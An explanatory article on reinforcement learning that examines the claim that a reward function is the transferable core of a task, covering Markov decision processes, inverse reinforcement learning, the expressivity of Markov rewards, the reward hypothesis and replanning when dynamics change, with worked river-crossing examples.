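# The reward function as the transferable core of a task, and how it defines the optimal policies

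## Markov decision processes and the origin of the claim

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The person who sets the task usually writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, rather than specifying which action to take in each situation. The learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In chess, the rule is simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

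Many researchers treat the reward function as the real content of a task, and the behaviour as something to work out from it. They usually argue that if the roads or the robot's motors change, a designer can compute new behaviour from the same reward, whereas a copy of the old behaviour was made for the old conditions. Someone who does not know an agent's goal can also work in the other direction, by watching what the agent does and asking which reward that behaviour would maximise. Whether either idea holds depends on details that are hard to state precisely in ordinary language, so the mathematical setting has to come first.

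### The parts of a decision process

The setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it by far the most popular model for describing an agent whose goals one wants to infer. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- the dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s';
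- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

Suppose a courier robot has to carry a parcel over a frozen river. It can walk straight across the ice in one move, with a 0.1 probability of falling into the water, or take a safe route over a bridge in nine moves. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 10, falling into the river gives a reward of −50, and either event ends the episode.

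A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may be random, so one writes it as a probability:

π(a|s) = the probability of taking action a in state s.

A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is the special case where one action has probability 1. (Economists use much of the same mathematics but, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, to them a "policy" is a tax rate or a regulation.)

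The agent's aim is to make its expected discounted return as large as it can. For a policy π that starts in state s, this return is

V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | s_0 = s ], with t running from 0 to infinity.

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, averaged over the possible random outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return from any starting state. The reward function sets the value of each reward, but the policy and the dynamics determine which rewards occur and how often.

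Crossing the ice gives the robot an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The bridge gives a certain reward of 10 on the ninth move, which is worth 10γ^8 after discounting. With γ = 0.9 that is about 4.3, so the bridge is the better route. With γ = 0.8 it is about 1.7, so the robot should cross the ice. The rewards and the river are the same in both cases, so it is already a little imprecise to say that the reward determines the optimal policy.

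### What the reward may depend on

Arora and Doshi list the three ways authors write the reward function. R(s) assigns a number to being in a state, R(s,a) to taking an action in a state, and R(s,a,s') to the whole transition, including the state the action led to. Each form includes the previous one as a special case, because a reward on states is a reward on state and action that ignores the action, and a reward on state and action is a reward on transitions that ignores the next state.

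As long as the dynamics never change, little hangs on the choice between R(s,a) and R(s,a,s'). The agent maximises an expectation, so one can replace the reward on each transition by its average over the possible next states:

R(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s'), summed over s'.

Every policy keeps the same return. In the robot example, a single reward of 4 replaces the 10 and the −50 that follow the move on to the ice.

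The average depends on P, though. Suppose the ice gets thinner and the crossing now succeeds only 70% of the time. The rewards on transitions are unchanged, and they now give the crossing a value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, but the averaged table still lists it as 4. With γ = 0.8, the bridge is worth 1.7, so a robot that plans from the table still chooses the ice. Before the ice thinned, both functions produced identical behaviour, so nobody watching the robot could have told which one it was using.

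A reward defined on states alone avoids this problem, since one can assign 10 to the far bank and −50 to the water, and neither number depends on the thickness of the ice. But such a reward can express less. If two actions lead to the same place and one of them drains the battery, a reward based only on place cannot distinguish them unless the state also includes the battery's charge.

The literature has no standard choice of arguments for the reward function. Rawat and Rust, who survey both the economic and machine-learning work, use R(s,a), while *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses R(s,a,s'). Two authors can therefore disagree about whether "the reward" carries over when the environment changes, and both be right under their own definitions.

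### Where the claim comes from

The problem of inferring an objective from behaviour is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which asks what objective a given controller optimises, and solved it for systems with a single input, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the version for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Roughly, the problem is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. This became known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

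One of Russell's reasons was scientific. Biologists had begun to use reinforcement learning to model how bees forage and how songbirds learn to sing. Such a model needs a reward function, but nobody has written one down for a bee, so whatever the modeller puts in is an empirical hypothesis that can be wrong. Russell's example was the horse. Physiologists had supposed that horses change gait to save energy, but later experiments traced the switch from trot to gallop to the forces on the animal's legs. The difficulty grows when several things matter at once. A bee may care about nectar, flying time, wind and predators, and it is hard to see how anyone could guess the relative weights without observing bees. Guessing them for people is harder still.

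The other reason was practical, and it has driven most of the work since. Designers often want a machine to do something that they can show but cannot score. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might give +1 for any action that reduces the difference in speed between the merging car and a car in traffic, and −1 for any action that increases it. This reward captures part of merging well but leaves out keeping a safe distance, and each such omission requires another term and more tuning. Recordings of people merging already exist, and if designers can extract the drivers' reward from them, they don't have to tune one by hand.

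Engineers have successfully used reward functions learned from human behaviour. In one well-known case, they learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter, which flew advanced manoeuvres. The McGill slides describe a car that learned from demonstrations in some parking lots and then planned a path through a different one. Its reward included terms for staying on the road, driving in reverse and the curvature of the path, among other things. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a reward function fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

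An algorithm can succeed in this way without finding the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives an algorithm whose policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, if that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may not recover the reward itself. This is good enough for copying an expert in the expert's environment, but much less reassuring for someone who wants to use the learned reward elsewhere.

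The sentence that people quote comes from *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper Russell wrote with Andrew Ng. Ng and Russell write that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...". Quotations usually leave out the part about the field's presupposition. Ng and Russell themselves suggest only that a reward function often describes behaviour much more economically than a policy does, and they offer the presupposition as support.

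*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* reports the claim and relies on it, but never argues for it. As its abstract sets out, the paper characterises the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, derives three algorithms for picking one of them, and tests these on simple problems. It names as a key issue that the set of such rewards is large (it even includes the reward that is zero everywhere), which is in tension with the confidence of the famous sentence. The rewards in its central theorem depend only on the state.

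Later sources changed the sentence's attribution or wording. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, quotes it as Ng and Russell's own opinion. The McGill slides keep the label "Presupposition" but omit the word "robust". *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) says the reward is "often considered" the most succinct description of a task, but doesn't say by whom. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) qualifies the claim the most, saying that identifying the reward can give more insight than learning a policy "in certain cases".

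Arora and Doshi come closest to giving a reason, which they credit to Russell. They argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function is unaffected, and if the new environment has extra states, one can extend the reward function to cover them but would have to discard the policy. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the reward function is correct and has the right form, and the example of the robot with the averaged table shows that having a reward function is not enough.

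### Taking the sentence apart

Part of the claim is true by definition if "task" simply means "reward function". *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* defines a task as a particular reward function for a given MDP, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the whole of reinforcement learning as a way to specify tasks through rewards. The claim could still be false in its adjectives, which conflate several properties that need separate tests.

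Together with the dynamics and the discount factor, the reward determines which policies are optimal, though several may tie. "Definition of the task" has to mean at least this much, or the reward would leave open what counts as doing the task well. The choice between ice and bridge has already shown that the reward alone is not enough to determine the optimal policies.

The reward function is "transferable" in the sense that it still applies when the dynamics change. This is perhaps also what Ng and Russell mean by "robust", which they do not define. Economists have long made a similar point in the Lucas critique, which warns against predicting the effects of a new government policy from behaviour under the old one. Transfer is much safer for a designer who wrote the reward and knows what they meant by it than for an observer who inferred it from behaviour in one environment, because the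 observer knows only that the function fitted there.

Calling the reward "succinct" means that it is a shorter description of the task than the policy is. This seems obvious for chess, and according to the McGill slides it is often true of tasks that need planning. The Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters, but a policy for routing everyone everywhere might well be larger.

Ng and Russell's proposal, like every use of IRL that goes beyond copying, depends on the reward being recoverable from behaviour, although they do not assert this in their sentence. Some people want the reward for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 recast IRL in terms of probabilities over reward functions, mention preference elicitation, where the aim is to learn what someone values, whether or not a robot ever acts on it. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not help people with this aim, since it only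 covers how well a policy performs.

A reward function may completely determine the optimal policies even if one can infer very little about the reward from those policies, just as two numbers determine their sum but can't be recovered from it.

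## How the reward and the dynamics together fix the optimal policies

An agent with three actions in each of twenty states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. In a Markov decision process, the search for an optimal policy splits into separate choices, one per state, so there is no need to compare the returns of every policy. The Bellman optimality equation, which justifies this split, also exactly describes the set of optimal policies.

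### The Bellman optimality equation

Let Q*(s,a), the action value, be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The action leads to some next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a) and brings a reward of R(s,a,s'). From s' the agent faces another decision problem of the same kind, and how it got there makes no difference, since the process is Markov. The best it can do from s' is to take the action with the highest value. All of this comes one step later, so it counts γ times as much. Together this gives

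Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ max Q*(s',a') ],

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. This is the Bellman optimality equation. (After an episode ends, all further value is 0.)

Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or is unique. Suppose two tables of values both satisfy the equation, and let d be the largest gap between them. When we substitute each table into the right-hand side and subtract, the rewards cancel. The two maxima differ by at most d, averaging over next states cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd. Each right-hand side equals its own table, so d ≤ γd, and since γ is below 1, d must be 0. The same reasoning shows that we can compute Q* by starting from any table of guesses and repeatedly replacing it with the result of substituting it into the right-hand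 side. With finitely many states and actions, each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was.

The table then gives the optimal policies. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state. If a policy sometimes takes a worse action in state s, its return from s is an average over first actions, of which none is worth more than the maximum and at least one is worth less, so its return is below the best achievable. If a policy takes only actions with the highest Q*, the best achievable returns satisfy the equation for that policy's own return. By the shrinking argument, that equation has only one solution, so the policy achieves those returns.

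There is therefore always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, since one can pick any best action in each state. The Bellman conditions also give designers a precise condition for rewriting a reward without changing the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses these conditions as constraints in a search for sparser rewards, so that the policies it targets come from the original optimal set. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, leaves that set unchanged.

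### The bridge and the road

From here on, the example is a robot that starts on one side of a river and has two ways to reach a goal on the other. Unlike in the courier example, the bridge is the risky option. "Bridge" reaches the goal with probability p, for a reward of 10, and otherwise drops the robot into the river, for a reward of −10. Either outcome ends the episode. "Road" takes one extra step, with reward 0, and then reaches the goal for the same reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

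One solves the Bellman equation by working backwards. Halfway along the road, the robot is one certain step from a reward of 10, so from the start

Q*(start, road) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.0

Q*(start, bridge) = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

In dry weather p = 0.98, so the bridge is worth 9.6 and is the only optimal choice. At p = 0.95 both routes are worth 9.0, so both are optimal, as is any policy that chooses randomly between them with any probabilities.

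In general, the bridge is the better route when p > (1 + γ)/2, so the choice depends on the dynamics and the discount factor as well as the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.995, and the road would be the better route even in dry weather.

The reward, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine the optimal policies only for an agent that maximises the average return. In an example from *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an agent starts in the corner of an 8-by-8 grid, can move only up or right, and chooses one of six cells on the diagonal at which to stop. With γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises the average return heads for the second cell, while two increasingly risk-averse agents head for the third and the fourth, where the rewards are less risky. Across three attitudes to risk and two ways of discounting, the same rewards and grid give six different optimal plans.

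### Which sets of policies a reward can single out

A policy is optimal when it takes a best action in every state, and this limits what a reward can express. Suppose that "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from every state. Then left and right are both best actions in every state, so a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is optimal too. No Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, action and next state) can therefore make only the first two policies optimal.

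People have goals like this. A country can have everyone drive on the left or on the right, and either works well, but a driver who changes sides at each junction is dangerous. If the state records only which junction the driver has reached, no reward on states and actions can capture the rule that either side is fine as long as the driver keeps to it.

If policies must be optimal from every state, the possible sets of optimal deterministic policies are exactly those that can be described by listing the allowed actions for each state separately. Under any dynamics, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly the policies that fit the list optimal. With two states and two actions, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies have this form. With four states and three actions, only 2,401 of roughly 2.4 × 10^24 sets do. So almost no set of policies can be the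 optimal set for some reward, although almost all sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would want.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, turned this kind of observation into a general study. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, a learner that maximises reward. They do not want to identify the task with an optimal policy, because this says nothing about the other policies. An agent that walks straight into a fire and one that idles at the start both fail to reach the goal, but Alice may well think the first much worse. They therefore consider three kinds of task:

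- a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for the highest value while every other policy does worse;
- an ordering of policies, which may rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, that is, of sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

For each kind of task, they prove that in at least one environment there is a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example with two states and two actions covers all three kinds. Alice wants Bob to use a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so are the two that use the same action in both states.

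For trajectories, the proof is simple arithmetic. Let r1 and r2 be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and q1 and q2 the rewards in the second. The good trajectories earn r1 + γq2 and r2 + γq1, and the bad ones earn r1 + γq1 and r2 + γq2. Both pairs have the same total, so the good trajectories cannot both earn more than both bad ones. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of dynamics or discount factor changes this result.

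The theorem shows that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as a claim about every finite environment. That is too strong, since in an environment with a single state Alice can reward only the actions she finds acceptable.

#### Value from the start state

Abel and colleagues judge a policy by its value from one start state, whereas the rule derived above concerns all states. Under each criterion, a reward can express some tasks that it cannot express under the other.

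For some tasks, no reward function makes only the accepted policies optimal. In another of their examples, the agent never reaches the second of two states, and Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. Measured from the start state, this policy has the same value as the one that takes action 2 in both states, whatever the rewards. The problem disappears if a policy must be optimal from every state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action a deterministic policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise, makes that policy optimal. No other policy is then optimal from every state.

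Other goals become easier to express, because the agent's location can serve as a memory of its earlier choices. Suppose that going left leads to one hall and going right to another, and that the agent chooses between left and right again in each hall. If it earns a reward of 1 for turning left in the left hall or right in the right hall, "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from the start state, while going left and then right earns nothing. The mixing argument fails here because the two policies never visit the same hall. Neither policy is optimal from every state, because each would choose wrongly in the hall it never enters.

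Abel and colleagues also mention a stricter standard, under which each acceptable policy must beat each unacceptable one from every state. The task of using each action once cannot be expressed under that standard either.

They also consider a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy. Suppose Alice rejects only the policy that takes action 2 in both states. She cannot make the other three tie for best without making the bad one optimal too, but she can rank the bad one last by giving action 1 a higher reward than action 2 in each state. Much of the apparent limit on what rewards can express comes from requiring the acceptable policies to tie exactly.

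#### Testing whether a suitable reward exists

The positive half of the paper is a procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the reward. Define

ρ(s,a) = Σ γ^t × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The weight ρ(s,a) depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s,a) R(s,a) over all states and actions, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves systems of these inequalities in polynomial time.

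To show that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, it is enough to show that the acceptable policies beat their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. At some point this series must move from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one, and the last unacceptable policy before that step is a neighbour. The acceptable policies beat this neighbour, which is at least as good as the policy where the series began, so they beat that policy too.

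The bridge example is small enough to do by hand. Let g be the reward for reaching the goal and w the reward for falling in the river. The bridge is the only optimal choice in dry weather if

0.98g + 0.02w > 0.9g, that is, if w > −4g.

With g = 10, any river penalty below 40 gives the same optimal policy. This is a small example of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell called a key issue. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) focuses on this ambiguity.

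Abel and colleagues also ran the procedure on small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike, as one would expect from the mixing argument. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since a designer's goals are not random sets.

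A second experiment used a well-known 4-by-3 grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Two policies counted as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the reward the procedure designed for these policies soon matched one of them exactly. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, the agent converged to a policy that did not quite match either, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

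The procedure works only if the reward values can be chosen freely. If they are restricted to a finite set, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it in general. The procedure also takes the environment as given, and a task may be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them.

### The reward hypothesis and its defenders

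These results bear on a broader claim, the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, the reward would be enough to define any task, but Abel and colleagues seem to have found counterexamples.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues (2022) reply that this depends on what one means by a goal. They take a goal to be a preference between histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent experiences, and between gambles over histories. An agent should prefer one policy to another if, from some time onward, it always prefers the histories the first policy produces to those the second produces. The environment limits which histories can occur, but it is not part of the goal.

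On this account, the example with the unreachable state is not a goal at all. The two policies produce identical histories, so there is nothing to prefer. The task of using each action once does describe a preference between histories, and Bowling and colleagues have to exclude it in another way. They prove that a Markov reward represents a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

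- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as one between B and C at the same odds, and conversely.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

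With only these four, a reward already exists, but it may depend on the whole history. One can define the reward for each new step as the amount by which it raises the utility of everything so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of the utility u, it requires that

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

for every possible first step t and some number γ(t) between 0 and 1. An earlier step may weaken a preference about what comes next, or cancel it, but may never reverse it. The task of using each action once requires exactly such a reversal, because after action 1 the agent should prefer action 2, and after action 2 it should prefer action 1.

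The theorem also covers the discount factor, which Abel and colleagues treated as part of the environment. In the theorem, the preferences determine γ(t), which may differ from step to step. An undiscounted sum is adequate only if the preferences meet a stronger condition, additivity. The complete set of preferences determines the reward up to its scale. An optimal policy constrains the reward far less, as the wide range of river penalties showed.

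#### Goals that break the axioms

We can therefore say precisely when the hypothesis holds and which goals it leaves out, some of which are quite ordinary.

The driver who may keep to either side but must not switch breaks the fifth axiom. The usual remedy is to add the relevant history to the state, here the side the driver last used. A reward machine does this systematically, using a small automaton to track that history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as supplying enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can each induce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Markov rewards can also induce some orderings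 that temporal logic cannot. If nothing in the environment or the policies is random, temporal logic can only sort policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three of them.

Some attitudes to risk also require a policy with memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose the opposite of what it received. No policy that ignores the past can do this, but again the state can be enlarged to include what the agent received.

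Enlarging the state does not help with goals that violate independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A uses 10 litres and earns 50. Plan B uses 14 litres and earns 80, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose each plan runs on only half the days, chosen at random, and on the other days the taxi follows an easy plan that uses 2 litres and earns 10. Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B earns more, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues accept that such constrained problems fall outside the hypothesis and give a similar example.

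Continuity fails for anyone who puts safety strictly first. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. If falling in the river is such an outcome, the robot should take the road for every p below 1. No finite penalty produces this behavior, because with a penalty of c for the river, the robot still crosses the bridge whenever the chance of falling is below 1/(10 + c). This threshold is 5% for a penalty of 10 and 0.1% for a penalty of 990, and it never reaches zero. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough instead of one, with the agent comparing safety first and using the ordinary reward only to break ties.

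For any single bridge that is not perfectly safe, a large enough penalty keeps the robot on the road. With p = 0.98, any penalty above 40 is enough. A fixed penalty fails only when the same reward has to work for bridges of every quality. This is a failure of transfer, so someone who studied only one bridge would not see it.

Completeness is perhaps the most contested axiom. Someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without such incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues would not deny this, since they say they aim to spell out what the hypothesis requires, not to affirm or refute it.

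The debate has since moved from the theorem to its assumptions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directedness, in which an organism's many particular aims, such as regulating its temperature, all serve its survival and reproduction. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward, a discount that varies with state and action, and a version of the Bellman equation from expected utility and dynamic consistency (roughly, that an agent does not later reject its own plans). The derivation needs an additional assumption when later choices are not fixed in advance.

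Abel and Ho give the most general answer, comparing a reward to a sentence's syntax and the preferences the reward expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences. They regard Bowling and colleagues' way of connecting policies to histories as one reasonable choice among several, and they leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt.

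This choice matters for the idea that a reward is transferable. If a task is a set of policies, it is tied to one environment, and a reward for it may only restate the policy. Bowling and colleagues object that this view leaves intelligence little to compute. For example, suppose a reward gives +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. If it prescribes the bridge, the bridge has value 1 and the road has value −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, whatever the value of p. A robot that maximises this reward would choose the bridge in any weather, even if it had collapsed.

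## Recomputing the policy when the dynamics change

A reward for reaching the goal, unlike one for stepping on to the bridge, leaves the route open, so the robot can reconsider it whenever conditions change. The transfer argument generalises this:

1. The reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and these numbers do not depend on how likely each outcome is.
2. Which policy is optimal depends on the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor.
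3. Only the dynamics have changed.
4. So the old policy may no longer be optimal, but one can keep the reward, put in the new dynamics and solve for a policy that is.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares computing a policy from a reward function to running a computer program. The reward function is the program, the environment is its input and the policy is its output. Someone who kept only the policy has no program to rerun when the environment changes. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis) argues that rewards, unlike policies and value functions, can transfer across changes in the dynamics because they specify "what the agent is to do but not how".

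### The bridge in wet weather

In dry weather, the bridge gets the robot to the goal with probability 0.98, so it is worth 9.6, and the road is worth 9. In rain, the probability drops to 0.7, so the bridge is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the road is still worth 9.

A robot that copied the dry-weather policy crosses the bridge and earns 4 on average. Its suboptimality, the reward it loses by not following the best policy, is 5. A robot that stored the dry-weather action values also crosses the bridge, because its table still lists 9.6 for the bridge and 9.0 for the road. A robot that kept the reward function and knows the new probability can redo the calculation, and it takes the road.

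The best choice switches at p = 0.95. The old policy is still optimal above that value, but below it, it loses 19 − 20p, which is only 0.2 at p = 0.94. This effect is much milder than Arora and Doshi suggest when they claim that even slight changes in the noise will probably make a learned policy unusable.

The Simulation Lemma, a general result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998, also counts against that claim. As Littman and colleagues informally put it, a policy that is optimal in a close enough model of an environment is nearly optimal in the environment itself. If the dynamics have changed only a little, the old environment is a close model of the new one, so the old policy should still do well. How much the dynamics can change before it does poorly depends on the rewards and the discount factor, because small errors add up over many steps. The transfer argument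 therefore matters most when the dynamics change a lot.

### What has to stay fixed

The third premise, that only the dynamics have changed, is more demanding than it looks.

The old reward function can be reused only if the states keep their meaning. If the river floods, "in the river" may mean a lost robot rather than a wet one, and −10 would no longer measure how bad that is. New states also need rewards. If the town adds a ferry, the designer has to decide how bad it is to be stranded on it, because the old reward function doesn't cover that state.

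The same reward still works when actions have different effects, as long as it is attached to outcomes. Rewiring the robot so that the command for "bridge" sends it down the road is just another change in the dynamics. But a reward attached to the commands would now favor the wrong route. A reward averaged over next states under the old dynamics fails too, as it did for the courier robot on thin ice.

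The discount factor applies per step, not per minute, so it must also be adjusted when the duration of a step changes. Suppose a software update makes the robot choose actions twice as often, so that each route takes twice as many steps. The road now takes two more steps than the bridge instead of one, and with γ still at 0.9, the robot prefers the bridge whenever p is above 0.905. To keep the old threshold of 0.95, the designer has to raise γ to √0.9, or about 0.949.

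### What replanning costs

Replanning takes computation and information. Solving the Bellman equation by repeated substitution with γ = 0.9 takes at most 44 rounds to reduce the largest error to 1% of its initial value, but with γ = 0.99 it can take up to 459. Each round goes through every state, action and possible next state. The old action values can make a good first guess if most of the environment is unchanged.

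It is often harder to find out what the new dynamics are. Some agents have no model of the dynamics and learn directly from experience which actions work. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that these "model-free" methods need a lot of data and have to relearn their policy when the dynamics change. On the bridge, such a robot must fall in at least once before it switches to the road, because a successful crossing only raises its estimate of the bridge's value. It may take even longer to notice that the weather has improved, because once it uses the road, it gets no evidence about the bridge unless it occasionally tries it.

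A robot with a model only needs to know whether the probability of crossing safely is above or below 0.95. If it watches 20 other robots cross in the rain, at least two will fall in with a probability of more than 99%, which is enough for it to choose the road. It would have to watch hundreds of crossings to tell 0.94 from 0.96, but a mistake there reduces its expected reward by only 0.2.

Some other ways of specifying a task require an exact model of the dynamics. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever and has two actions, each with some probability of keeping it there. If the first action never fails and the second fails on average once in a million steps, only the first is acceptable, since the second is certain to fail eventually. No finite number of trials can establish that an action never fails, so an approximate model isn't good enough. A discounted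 reward is less sensitive to small errors in the model because it gives little weight to failures in the distant future.

### What survives of a value function

The stored action values became inaccurate when rain changed the dynamics, even though the rewards used to compute them were still correct. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a Q-function combines the rewards with the order in which they arrive, which depends on the policy and the dynamics. These two contributions can't be separated using the value 9.6 alone.

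Successor features keep the two parts separate. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is a weighted sum of features of each transition:

r(s,a,s') = φ(s,a,s') · w.

The successor features ψ^π(s,a) are the expected discounted sum of φ when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The action value is then

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w.

In the bridge example, let the first feature be 1 when the robot reaches the goal and the second be 1 when it falls in the river. The weights are w = (10, −10), and in dry weather

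ψ(start, bridge) = (0.98, 0.02)

ψ(start, road) = (0.9, 0).

Multiplying these gives 9.6 and 9.0, as before. Now suppose the weather stays dry but the reward for a fall is −60 instead of −10. The weights become (10, −60), the bridge is worth 8.6, and the robot switches to the road without any planning or new experience. If it rains instead, the weights are still right, but ψ for the bridge should be (0.7, 0.3), and the robot has to learn or compute this. Successor features therefore make it easy to adapt to new rewards under the same dynamics, while the transfer argument addresses the opposite case, in which the dynamics change and the reward function stays the same.

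In longer tasks, ψ depends on what the agent does later, and the stored policies were optimal for old rewards. The method therefore stores ψ for several old policies, evaluates each policy with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, though it may not be optimal. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, it can be worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The method suits a firm with a stable production line whose product prices keep changing.

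Behavioural foundation models train on experience without rewards and then produce a nearly optimal policy for a new reward, with no further learning or planning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) defines such a model as one for a given MDP, a restriction that matters when the dynamics change. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested a leading method on a grid whose walls and doors moved from episode to episode. Trained on a single layout, the method found the right policy, but when trained on a mixture, it averaged over the possible futures and its policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those in the training data.

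The robot at the river would also do worse if it averaged in this way. If half its experience came from dry days and half from wet ones, it would estimate p at 0.84 and value the bridge at 6.8. It would always take the road and lose 0.6 on every dry day.

Bobrin and colleagues add a network that infers the current dynamics from a short trajectory without rewards. Their versions earned up to twice as much reward as the other methods they tested, and also worked under dynamics absent from the training data. However, they still need that trajectory to get information about the new dynamics.

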